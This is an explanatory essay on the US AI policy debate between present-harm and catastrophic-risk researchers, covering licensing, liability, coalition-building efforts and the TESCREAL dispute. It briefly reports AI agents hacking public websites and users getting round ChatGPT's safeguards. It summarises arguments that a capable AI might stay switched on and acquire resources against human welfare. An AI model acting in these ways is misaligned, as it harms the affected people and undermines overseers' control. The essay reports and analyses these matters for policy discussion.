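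Arnold also shared AI Now's concern about who pays. Victims are likely to sue the business nearest to them, which may be small and unable to change the model. He wanted victims to be able to recover the full amount from any responsible company, leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves. He also wanted limits on contracts that let powerful developers pass their liability to weaker customers. These two rules would help a rejected job applicant as much as the victim of a cyberattack, and they are probably the best common ground in the liability debate.

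### The case for a licence

A regulator that can refuse a licence can act before an accident, rather than trying to collect $10 trillion in damages afterwards. On 25 October 2023, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wrote to eight members of Congress to support federal licensing. They asked legislators to reject "the false choice" between documented harms and potential catastrophe. Their examples included biased algorithms, lost jobs, and an AI system for drug discovery that people could repurpose to design tens of thousands of chemical weapons in hours.

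Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) sets out a tiered system in which licences would be compulsory for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems, and the most capable models would face the strictest scrutiny. Independent evaluators would test for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers of advanced systems would have to show that these were "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

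This standard is much harder to meet for some dangers than for others. A regulator can measure how hiring software treats men and women, but nobody in 2023 knew how to demonstrate that a far more capable model would stay under human control. Read literally, the standard would have kept such models off the market until the science improved. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a pause in March, would have had little objection to that.

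The two organisations wanted a new oversight body similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. That agency was an odd model, because it mostly sets standards and orders recalls, while American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Drug regulation is closer to what the organisations described. The AI Now Institute's *Appendix 3 Comparison of FDA Mechanisms and AI Regulatory Proposals* explains that drug and device makers design their own studies, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the designs and inspects trial sites and factories. AI Now's interest in the comparison suggests that approval before sale could appeal to present-harm researchers too.

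### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the licensing plan that the letter supported. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the text, which is about a page long. The plan contains versions of all three measures that the Center for AI Safety had endorsed.

- **Licensing:** companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, would register with an independent body. They would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.
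- **Liability:** victims could sue when AI breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognise. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, did not cover AI.
- **Human review:** people would have the right to know when AI was making a decision about them, and to have a person review it.

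The framework also called for export controls, watermarks on deepfakes and access to data for independent researchers. Its licensing proposal was milder than the joint letter's. It would require developers to maintain certain programmes, whereas Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted proof that the system itself was fair and safe.

Catastrophic-risk organisations liked Hawley and Blumenthal's framework. Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* wholeheartedly supported five elements, including licences for models like GPT-4 and liability for developers. It did not list licences for facial recognition or the right to human review. These omissions suggest which parts each group would have defended if the senators had started to bargain, though they do not amount to opposition.

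Experts linked to the *Managing AI Risks* paper also called for more selective rules than the joint letter did. Common Dreams reported that they wanted governments to be ready to license future systems that could evade human control. They asked for developers to be liable for harms that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". That standard would work well for a biased hiring tool, because the bias is foreseeable. It would protect people less well against novel dangers, because courts may treat an unexpected ability as unforeseeable and award nothing, as Arnold warned the Senate.

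### Large firms and open models

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the framework at a Senate hearing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*. Microsoft's support did not reassure people who feared that licensing would protect the largest technology companies from competition. Low (2023) names the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as the leading voices in Washington of concern about a handful of dominant firms. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had raised a similar objection in May.

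If the tests and lawyers for a licence cost $10 million, a firm worth $50 billion spends 0.02 per cent of its value, while a start-up worth $20 million spends half of its own. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, which would make it harder for industry to capture the agency but would not reduce the cost of a licence.

Tiers could lower the cost of licensing for small firms by requiring the expensive tests only for the most capable models. This works for catastrophic risk if only a few rich companies can build such models. It works less well for present harms, because a small company can sell biased hiring software to thousands of employers. Exempting small developers would protect competition but leave many job applicants unprotected. Developer liability has almost the opposite effect on competition from licensing, since it spares small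 firms from paying for large developers' mistakes.

Openly released models divided people more sharply. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can remove the model's safeguards. People worried about catastrophe would therefore see an obvious gap in a licence that did not cover open release, but published weights also let researchers who study bias inspect models in ways that companies usually refuse. Open Future noted that the AI Now brief had no separate provisions for open-source AI, so the center could endorse it without taking a side.

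The dispute extends to liability. Meta's LLaMA model leaked a week after the company announced it, and Arnold suggested making developers strictly liable for what criminals do with stolen models. But he recognized that a rule covering only stolen models would give companies a perverse incentive to publish their weights, since public weights cannot be stolen. Extending the rule to open models would discourage a major source of innovation. He suggested possible compromises, including limiting the rule to the largest developers or letting others apply for protection from it.

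### Whether one set of rules prepares the ground for the other

In April 2024 the American law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin made the broadest case for treating the two problems together. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, they argued that rules against present harms make it easier to regulate catastrophic risks later. Legislators who have already passed an AI law can amend it when a new threat appears. A law that lets regulators screen models for bias before release also gives them a better chance of noticing a dangerous one.

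They also thought fear of catastrophe could help address present harms, by bringing money and votes to regulation from people who do not normally care about discrimination or privacy. Their best example of work that serves both was red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A team looking for toxic output also learns how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Liability for driverless-car accidents could likewise teach companies to test AI carefully in unfamiliar settings.

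This is partly plausible, since expanding a regulator that already has staff, legal powers and experience would be easier than creating a new one. But Tokson and colleagues cited no case in which a law against one danger had later grown to cover the other. They also suggested that laws about immediate harms might deter open-source development, which they counted as an advantage, though many present-harm researchers would consider it a disadvantage.

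Their claim that there is "little reason to think" action on one risk will impede action on another now looks too confident, because Congress can override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that combined national rules with a three-year suspension of some state laws. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft with stronger powers would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, a federal law aimed at preventing catastrophe could remove state protections against discrimination. In 2023, Arnold asked for any federal AI law to include a clause preserving people's existing rights to sue under state law, which both groups would have reason to insist on.

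### What Congress had done by late 2026

The EU adopted part of AI Now's programme by putting duties on the developers of general-purpose models. In the United States, Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed version of the framework ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress never enacted the proposed licensing regime.

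In September 2025 he and Hawley introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, including as an open release, or pay at least $1 million a day, but the bill does not require them to pass any test. Within 360 days, the department would recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements.

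The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" still reflects the combined agenda. It includes loss of control, deceptive behaviour by AI and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". But the computing threshold would exclude the hospital software and the Dutch risk model, and the bill drops the earlier plan's right to human review.

Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote a year later. They cited recent cases in which groups of AI agents had hacked public websites. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of these bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

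The administration had meanwhile begun to control the release of the strongest models without a licensing statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) criticises this control as secretive and open to political abuse. A president who can block a model might demand changes to its answers about politics before allowing its release. This is a serious objection to vague licensing standards such as "ethical", and neither group had emphasised it in 2023.

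The hacking incidents, which resemble the smaller accidents for which Weil wanted punitive damages, also revived interest in liability. Hawley's proposal was more cautious than Weil's. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he introduced it with the Democrat Chris Murphy. It would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence. At the Senate hearing on liability, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability and pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals.

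On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A third party is somebody who never bought or used the product, such as a company that an agent has hacked. Job applicants rejected by an employer's software are also third parties, though the draft was not mainly about them. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

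## How could people who disagreed about the danger work together?

A legislator who worries about rejected job applicants and another who worries about rogue AI agents can vote for the same liability bill without agreeing which problem is worse. In 2021 two AI policy researchers, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed that the two groups cooperate through bargains like this. In 2023 other people suggested comparing the dangers with ordinary risk-management tools, and several organisations brought together people with different worries to talk.

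### Agreeing on what to do but not why

Stix and Maas borrowed their idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wanted to explain how courts decide cases when judges disagree about basic values. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argued that judges agree on a result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper questions. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement. Such agreements are also common outside courts. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they believe that humans have duties to nature, that ecosystems need those species to stay stable, or that an obscure plant might one day provide a medicine. Sunstein also mentioned strict liability, which Weil later proposed for AI. Some people favour it because it is efficient, some because of how it distributes losses, and some because they think it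 protects basic rights.

His most detailed example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on theory and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

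Such agreements let busy people reach a decision, and those who lose can keep their principles and try again later. But the agreements can also be bad. Sunstein acknowledged that the commission might have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines by relying on past practice.

He was writing mainly about judges, who have to decide the case in front of them. Researchers are under much less pressure. A present-harm researcher who distrusts the Future of Life Institute can decline to sign its letter and carry on with her own work.

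According to *Bridging the gap*, the method suits issues that require action soon but on which disagreement is likely to last. Stix and Maas thought AI policy was such an issue, though they admitted that others might dispute this. They feared that policymakers would come to see quarrelling researchers as rival interest groups, and that both sides would lose their best chance to influence the rules while the field was still new.

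They supported this with three cases from the history of technology. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on specific policy goals and built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, which contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant DNA research. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a public dispute in 2003 that left outsiders with a caricature of their field. These cases make the argument plausible, but three chosen examples cannot show that unity caused the successes. The missile scientists also had an easier task, because they all opposed the same weapon.

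### Four subjects for a bargain

Stix and Maas suggested four areas in which the groups could support the same policies:

- **Publishing AI research:** both groups could ask researchers to consider misuse before releasing their work. Some would be thinking of criminals and the abuse of vulnerable people, others of the open development of much more powerful systems.
- **Military AI:** campaigners from both sides had already worked together for years on international rules, with the Future of Life Institute among them.
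- **Disinformation:** a society that can no longer tell what is true will handle any danger badly, whether the danger is present or future.
- **Covert influence:** present-harm researchers object to companies and governments that use opaque systems to steer people's behaviour. Catastrophic-risk researchers also fear "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones.

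Only the military example had much of a track record. Stix and Maas also proposed joint research on questions that would be useful whichever danger people feared most, such as whether companies fix a biased or unsafe product after someone publicly names it, and whether codes of ethics change how programmers behave. This research would cost little and would not require either group to endorse the other's priorities.

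### When somebody has to interpret the bargain

The method works poorly when people agree on wording they understand differently. Sunstein pointed out that legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". Officials who took no part in the agreement then have to decide what the words require.

Suppose both groups support a rule that developers must consider misuse before publishing anything about a powerful model. A developer then refuses to release its training data, saying criminals could exploit it. Catastrophic-risk researchers might approve. Present-harm researchers who wanted to check the data for bias would suspect the developer of using the rule to avoid scrutiny. Each group would be applying the rule as it had understood it, and the official in charge would have no agreed purpose to use in settling the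 dispute.

A more specific rule would avoid this, for example by letting developers keep the data private but requiring them to show it to accredited auditors. The two groups would take longer to negotiate such a rule, but they could still do it without discussing the chance of extinction. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes the same move in law, where people who disagree about an abstract question turn to a more particular one.

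Stix and Maas gave similar advice. They counted a certification scheme with named safety tests as a real agreement, but not a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They thought a vague agreement would be the worst outcome, because it would produce no policy and still discourage people from arguing about their differences. The licensing standard that Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 is vague in this way.

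The Sentencing Commission could rely on what judges had done before, and officials regulating hiring software could do the same. But officials judging whether a model was too dangerous to release had almost no precedents in 2023, so they would have had to do far more of the interpreting.

Even a precise agreement may not last. Two groups might support the same testing law while models are weak, then disagree when a test reveals a frightening ability and one group demands a halt to development. Stix and Maas accepted that such agreements could be brittle and called them a stopgap. They also saw that agreeing early on one policy might end a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy.

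The method has worked best on narrow requests that people could support without having an opinion about superintelligence. By September 2024, Bristow and colleagues could cite open letters asking for general-purpose AI to be included in the EU's AI Act, for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, and for legal protection for independent researchers who evaluate AI systems.

### Putting both dangers on one chart

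Henrik Skaug Sætra, of Østfold University College in Norway, and John Danaher, a legal academic in Galway, thought the two groups could go further and discuss how serious each danger was. In the summer of 2023 they were struck by how odd the quarrel would seem to a professional risk manager, whose job is to deal with very different risks at once.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, imagined a chemical company that might spill something toxic next week and might also go out of business in the long run because it depends on fossil fuels. If two executives each raised one of these problems, a sensible board would plan for both and match its effort to the size of each risk, rather than ask which executive was distracting attention from the other.

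The usual tool for comparing risks is a risk matrix, a chart with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Sætra and Danaher tentatively placed human extinction through runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower overall impact. They stressed that a proper assessment might move either one.

Two people can disagree about which danger is greater solely because they disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a biased system is nearly certain to cause 100 units of harm and an AI catastrophe would cause 100,000. Expected harm is the amount of harm multiplied by its probability, so for the biased system it is about 100. Ana thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 per cent, which gives an expected harm of 50, half that of the biased system. Ben thinks the chance is 5 per cent, which gives 5,000, or 50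 times that of the biased system.

Ana and Ben can use the calculation to see what they need to argue about. The two dangers are equal when the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, so they need to decide whether the true figure is above or below that. They cannot look it up, because there have been no comparable catastrophes to count. A chart with only a few broad boxes might even hide the disagreement, because Ana and Ben could both put catastrophe under "low likelihood" and wrongly think they agreed.

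The comparison also depends on other judgments. If the biased system does 100 units of harm every year for ten years, the total is 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe has to reach 1 per cent to match it. If Ana thinks harm to people who are already badly off should count double, as some present-harm researchers might, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. Some scholars cited by Sætra and Danaher think that deciding which risks to measure, and how, is a political act. The example gives them some support, because nobody can choose the weights by observation alone.

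The larger expected harm is not always the better one to spend money on either. One consideration in the risk-management textbook that Sætra and Danaher used is how much further a risk can be controlled. A budget that halved the harm from the biased system would save 50 units. By Ben's estimates, the same budget would prevent as much expected harm from catastrophe if it cut the probability from 5 per cent to 4.95 per cent. But if he thought current safety research was unlikely to achieve even that, he should fix the biased system first.

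### Tolerate, treat, transfer or terminate

After assessing a risk, a company has four standard responses. It can tolerate the risk, accepting it for now. It can treat the risk by making changes that reduce it, as a hospital does when it has biased software retrained. It can transfer the risk to someone else, such as by buying insurance. Or it can terminate the activity that creates the risk. Sætra and Danaher classed the pause letter as a call for temporary termination. They pointed out that a company could accept the extinction statement as true and still tolerate the risk.

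They noted that transferring a risk is attractive to a corporation but not to society as a whole, which has nobody to hand it to. Society has its own methods of managing risk, including insurance, liability law and direct government intervention.

Separating the size of a risk from the response to it is probably the most useful part of their proposal, because people who disagree about the size may still agree on the response. Suppose a set of tests and a long pause in development would each halve the chance of catastrophe, but the tests would cause 10 units of harm and the pause would cause 1,000 by delaying benefits.

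| | Ana (0.05% chance) | Ben (5% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from catastrophe | 50 | 5,000 |
| Benefit of halving the chance | 25 | 2,500 |
| Are the tests worth 10 units? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the pause worth 1,000 units? | No | Yes |

Ana and Ben can campaign together for the tests even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. They will still disagree about the pause, just as some critics of the pause letter in 2023 opposed the pause but supported the letter's other recommendations. If Ana thought the chance of catastrophe was zero, she would consider even the cheap tests a waste of money unless they also caught some present harm.

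Sætra and Danaher hoped that present-harm researchers would use the method to make their own case, for instance by arguing that the other side was giving extinction too much weight when public attention was scarce. The two sides could then discuss whether attention was that scarce. They might even cooperate tactically to pass a law covering both kinds of risk while politicians were interested.

Sætra and Danaher doubted that the sharpest critics would agree to fill in a matrix. Emily Bender had said that people worried about extinction were "not natural allies" of those working on real, short-term risks. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had linked concern about extinction to an ideology rooted in eugenics. For someone who holds that view, even including extinction in the matrix would concede too much. Sætra and Danaher still saw a chance, "perhaps slim", of a truce like the one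 Stix and Maas had proposed, limited to a few measures such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses.

### Two days at Stanford

To work together, the two groups had to talk to each other, and some early conversations had gone badly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* relays anecdotes about catastrophic-risk researchers who went to present-harm conferences and asked people there why they dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI. Such direct questions may be normal among catastrophic-risk researchers, but the people they asked felt interrogated and became more distrustful.

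The best-documented attempt at cooperation was the Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety, held at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023. Two Stanford centres organised it with Seth Lazar's group at the Australian National University. Its stated aim was to get AI safety researchers talking with researchers who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The speakers came from universities and from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the AI platform Hugging Face and the research institute AI2.

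At least one speaker at Stanford had publicly criticised the extinction statement. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, had objected in the spring that concentrating on existential threats implied that other harms "are not happening or are not of consequence". At Stanford he spoke about alignment, the central problem for researchers focused on catastrophic risks. He proposed that AI systems should learn the norms of the communities they work in, partly by training on stories, because nobody can write down human values precisely enough to leave no loopholes. The audience asked who in a community would decide its norms. Riedl could say only that they should be the norms of the people who interact with the system.

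In several other talks, speakers took a technical idea from one group and raised a social question about it. Hadfield-Menell did this with his proof about what happens to things that a machine's goal leaves out. Nathan Lambert of AI2 did it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of making chatbots helpful and polite. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the first. Lambert pointed out that the method assumes people's preferences are stable, do not depend on context, and can be added together. Outsiders can seldom check these assumptions because companies keep most of their preference models secret.

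Valenzuela and Harding report that participants widely agreed the method was a limited way of aligning models with human interests, and that many thought it came too late in a model's development. A catastrophic-risk researcher could conclude that companies do not know how to control their models, while a present-harm researcher could conclude that companies are training them on the wrong people's preferences. Both would want better methods and more openness.

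Shalaleh Rismani of Mila presented a technique from safety engineering called System Theoretic Process Analysis. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a death or a wrongly refused benefit. She then maps who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for actions by those controllers that could lead to a loss. Because the analysis begins with losses, people who disagreed about the probability of catastrophe could still start work together. But the technique assumes that people already know which losses matter and have some control over the system. Catastrophic-risk researchers worry about losing that control, so the technique is better suited to keeping a system manageable than to dealing with one that has escaped.

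Some participants wanted a much broader idea of safety. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that it had to include the mines, factories and low-paid workers that AI depends on, and that people in poorer countries should help govern the technology. Audience members asked who could speak for those people, and how to consult them without delaying justice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford presented an index that rates AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. No developer in the index disclosed how its main model was affecting the world.

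Shazeda Ahmed also suggested that present-harm researchers could learn from how the catastrophic-risk community had built itself. It had grown quickly through online forums, careers advice, forecasting sites and prize competitions.

The workshop ended with general agreement that a wider coalition should work on AI safety, but Valenzuela and Harding record no joint statement or shared policy. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, Lazar, who was an organiser and so not a neutral judge, considered the event "proof positive" of his case for a sociotechnical approach, and he and other participants were planning more events. None of the 12 talks in the workshop's report was mainly about how to keep control of a system that resists it, so catastrophic-risk researchers heard a good deal about the other group's concerns but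 little about their own central fear.

### Smaller meetings and maps of opinion

In 2023 people also held informal sessions alongside FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and alongside the annual workshop of CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Bristow and Thorburn wrote that the sessions were meant to help the two sides talk, but they named no participants and reported no results. Their 2024 revision does not mention the sessions.

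Other organisations tried to find out what people believed before asking them to compromise. Soon after the pause letter, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Mapping the AI Hyperspace* invited anyone to vote anonymously on short statements about AI and add their own. The project used Polis, software that groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that unite or divide them. Participants who almost agreed with a statement could rewrite it until they did agree. The organisers called bridging between viewpoints "both possible and necessary", and planned to use the results in public assemblies. They warned that the exercise could not be fully representative because it depended on volunteers.

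In 2023 the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research laboratory, published its own map of the debate, "Mapping the Discourse on AI Safety & Ethics". Bristow and Thorburn praised it as an attempt to use evidence to chart opinions without reducing them to two camps. The laboratory studied both the social side of AI and much more speculative futures. That October the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, recommended a $500,000 grant for two of the laboratory's other projects (*AI Objectives Institute*, 2023). A present-harm researcher who distrusted the funder might therefore have hesitated to treat the laboratory as neutral.

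Maps like these can correct false impressions of what the other side thinks, but they cannot show who is right. They are most useful to people already willing to learn they were wrong about their opponents.

### Sharing a stage

Two public conversations that autumn each brought together people known for different concerns, but the evidence does not support calling either one a reconciliation.

On 4 October Geoffrey Hinton spoke in Toronto with Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which neural networks had a famous success in a 2012 competition. Radical Ventures, the venture capital firm that organised the talk, says it was the first time the two had shared a stage. The event opened a course for founders of AI companies, and Stanford HAI's *Simulcast* (2023) shows that Li's university screened it live. They retold the story of that competition,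 and Hinton spoke about his fears for advanced AI. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk about responsible AI* presents them as hoping the technology would develop safely and responsibly. Most people on either side of the quarrel would have shared that hope, but there is no record that Hinton and Li asked the two sides to make peace.

Joy Buolamwini, whose research had exposed racial and gender bias in facial analysis software, appeared with Sam Altman in San Francisco on 7 November. The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI* (2023) reports that they discussed regulation and fair access to AI before an audience of more than 75, and that both warned of AI's risks. The Commonwealth Club (2023) hosted the conversation as part of the tour for Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI*, and advertised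 her belief that computers reflect the aspirations and limitations of the people who make them. Altman had signed the extinction statement, but he attended as the head of a company whose products Buolamwini's field examines. The event is better evidence that a critic and a chief executive could talk politely than that present-harm and catastrophic-risk researchers had reached agreement.

### Bristow and Thorburn's advice

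In December 2023 Thorin Bristow and Luke Thorburn asked people working on AI to stop thinking of themselves as members of two camps. They feared that the dispute would become a matter of identity, as arguments over climate change and Covid-19 had. Once people's opinions on every question match their group's, fewer people have the trust of both sides.

Bristow and Thorburn thought most people would welcome efforts to bring the two sides together if each made reasonable concessions. For instance, some present-harm researchers wanted catastrophic-risk researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful and attracting investors and recruits. A catastrophic-risk researcher could admit this without changing her estimate of the danger. Bristow and Thorburn believed that only a minority rejected such efforts altogether, but they did not cite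 a survey.

The 2024 revision turned the general appeal into five recommendations. Governments and other large institutions could assign different dangers to different departments, so that staff would not have to agree on one order of priority, although someone would still have to divide the budget. Researchers could work with people from other fields and backgrounds. Where suitable, the public could have a say through citizens' assemblies and similar processes.

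Bristow and colleagues also wanted researchers to test disputed claims wherever they could. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents identify the assumption that divides them, then design a study whose result both will accept. This might bring Ana and Ben closer to agreement if they disagreed about something measurable, such as how much a current model helps a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. It would help less if they disagreed about whether people will be able to control a machine that nobody has built.

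Their remaining suggestion was to become a "surprising validator", a term they took from work by Sunstein and the economist Edward Glaeser. People are more likely to believe a claim when it comes from somebody they expected to deny it. A present-harm researcher who said that some recent advances in AI were real would be more persuasive to her colleagues than Hinton would be. The same goes for a catastrophic-risk researcher who criticised her own side for dismissing discrimination. This is the easiest of the five suggestions to try because one person can start alone, though that person may lose friends.

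Some later institutions, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, were built on the idea that safety and ethics belong together. Its conference proceedings include a study by Roytburg and Miller of the divide between the two fields. The association gives people in both fields somewhere to publish and meet, but its name alone does not show how many of them have joined, or whether those who attend its conferences go on to work together.

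## Why did critics on both sides refuse?

Some researchers rejected the calls for unity because they thought there was nothing to reunite. Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", made this case in her July 2023 essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". Two journalists had asked her about the apparent split between AI safety and AI ethics. She objected that a schism divides something that was once whole, and that these two fields never had been. The essay's opening, which the technology site OODA Loop republished, describes one side as making noise about "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue" and the other as addressing harm that automation is already doing.

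The history mostly supports her, since the two fields have different origins, but they could still become allies. Her stronger objection was that only one side was dealing with real harm, while the other's fears came from fantasy. Bristow and colleagues cite the essay as dismissing the extinction worry as worthless. They also quote its explanation that the worry appeals to elites because they are unlikely to be harmed by AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

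Bristow and colleagues also list grievances that help explain the refusal. Catastrophic-risk researchers had dismissed the other group's concerns as "pet issues", and some had gloated over the press coverage of their own ideas. Some present-harm researchers had suffered professionally for raising problems, often at companies that now invest in preventing catastrophe. Someone with that experience might expect allies to use her reputation to support warnings she thought were false.

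Häggström nevertheless considers the two groups natural allies, since both want caution and both face opposition from accelerationists such as Andreessen. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when users were already getting round its safeguards to obtain racist slurs and drug recipes. Alexander argued that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs, and that until somebody solved this, neither people who wanted less racist AI nor people who feared being killed by it would get what they wanted.

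This is a good answer for harms that companies are trying to prevent, but it does not cover surveillance software that works as its buyers intend. People also did not always take the sides Häggström hoped they would. At a public debate in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued that AI threatens humanity's existence. Their opponents were Yann LeCun of Meta, an accelerationist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists.

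### The objection to the ideology

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, objected to the beliefs they saw behind the warnings. They named these beliefs "TESCREAL", for transhumanism (enhancing people with technology), extropianism and cosmism (filling space with new kinds of mind), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman intelligence fairly soon), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their 2024 paper, in which they ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and trace the values behind that goal to eugenics.

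According to Häggström, Torres argues against an alliance on the grounds that catastrophic-risk researchers and accelerationists both ultimately want to build superintelligence. In Torres's view, the researchers want a slowdown only until they think they can control a superintelligence, and will then join the race to build one. Torres regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, and so sees little value in allies who only want to build it later. Torres also fears what longtermists might do to secure a future containing trillions of people. If the end is paradise, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table for protecting and preserving this end?"

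Häggström concedes that some facts fit this account. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing to develop AI. Until recently, many catastrophic-risk researchers avoided talking about slowing AI down, for fear of sounding like Luddites.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replied that the label treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to wipe out humanity. Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths that AI could prevent. Brennan grants that both men assume the future will soon become very strange, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should elect their leaders. Knowing about this shared assumption may be useful to an outsider, but the two men do not share a programme.

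Brennan also found little evidence that longtermists sacrifice living people to future ones. Large effective altruist funders generally spread their money across helping both. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who believes AI might cause extinction within 30 years has reason to worry, whatever they think about the distant future. Häggström therefore suggested that his own side put less weight on longtermism in public. He thought it simpler to point out that AI might kill people who are alive now.

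He was angrier about how Gebru and Torres had argued. They quoted Hinton's remark ranking replacement by smarter machines above discrimination, but cut its last 14 words, which called for urgent action on discrimination. Bristow and colleagues were more conciliatory. They wanted people to separate the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it, such as one that gives AGI a grand role in human history. They also noted that critics of TESCREAL admit they are unsure how many AI developers believe in it.

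The replies rebut the charge of guilt by association well, since the origins of a worry do not make it false. They are weaker against Torres's prediction that the allies would eventually split. But according to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so Torres and Yudkowsky could ask for the same law today. Stix and Maas had proposed this kind of bargain.

### Did the critics have an argument?

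Catastrophic-risk researchers had their own complaint, which was that the other side dismissed loss of control without saying why. Häggström set out the case he wanted critics to answer:

1. People can build a machine that greatly surpasses them at whatever it takes to gain control of the world.
2. They could do so fairly soon.
3. Unless they take great care over the machine's goals, it may pursue aims that conflict with human welfare.

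Häggström supported the first step by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, which is very unlikely to have found the best possible design. The second step depends on forecasts, which he admitted were uncertain. The third depends on the ideas that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. He conceded that nobody had proved this step.

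He found that present-harm researchers rarely said which step of the argument failed. Melanie Mitchell called the danger "just science fiction" at the June debate. Häggström replied that someone in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing in 1969. Bristow and colleagues record similar complaints that critics ridiculed the worry, for example by calling it a fetish and calling language models "spicy autocorrect".

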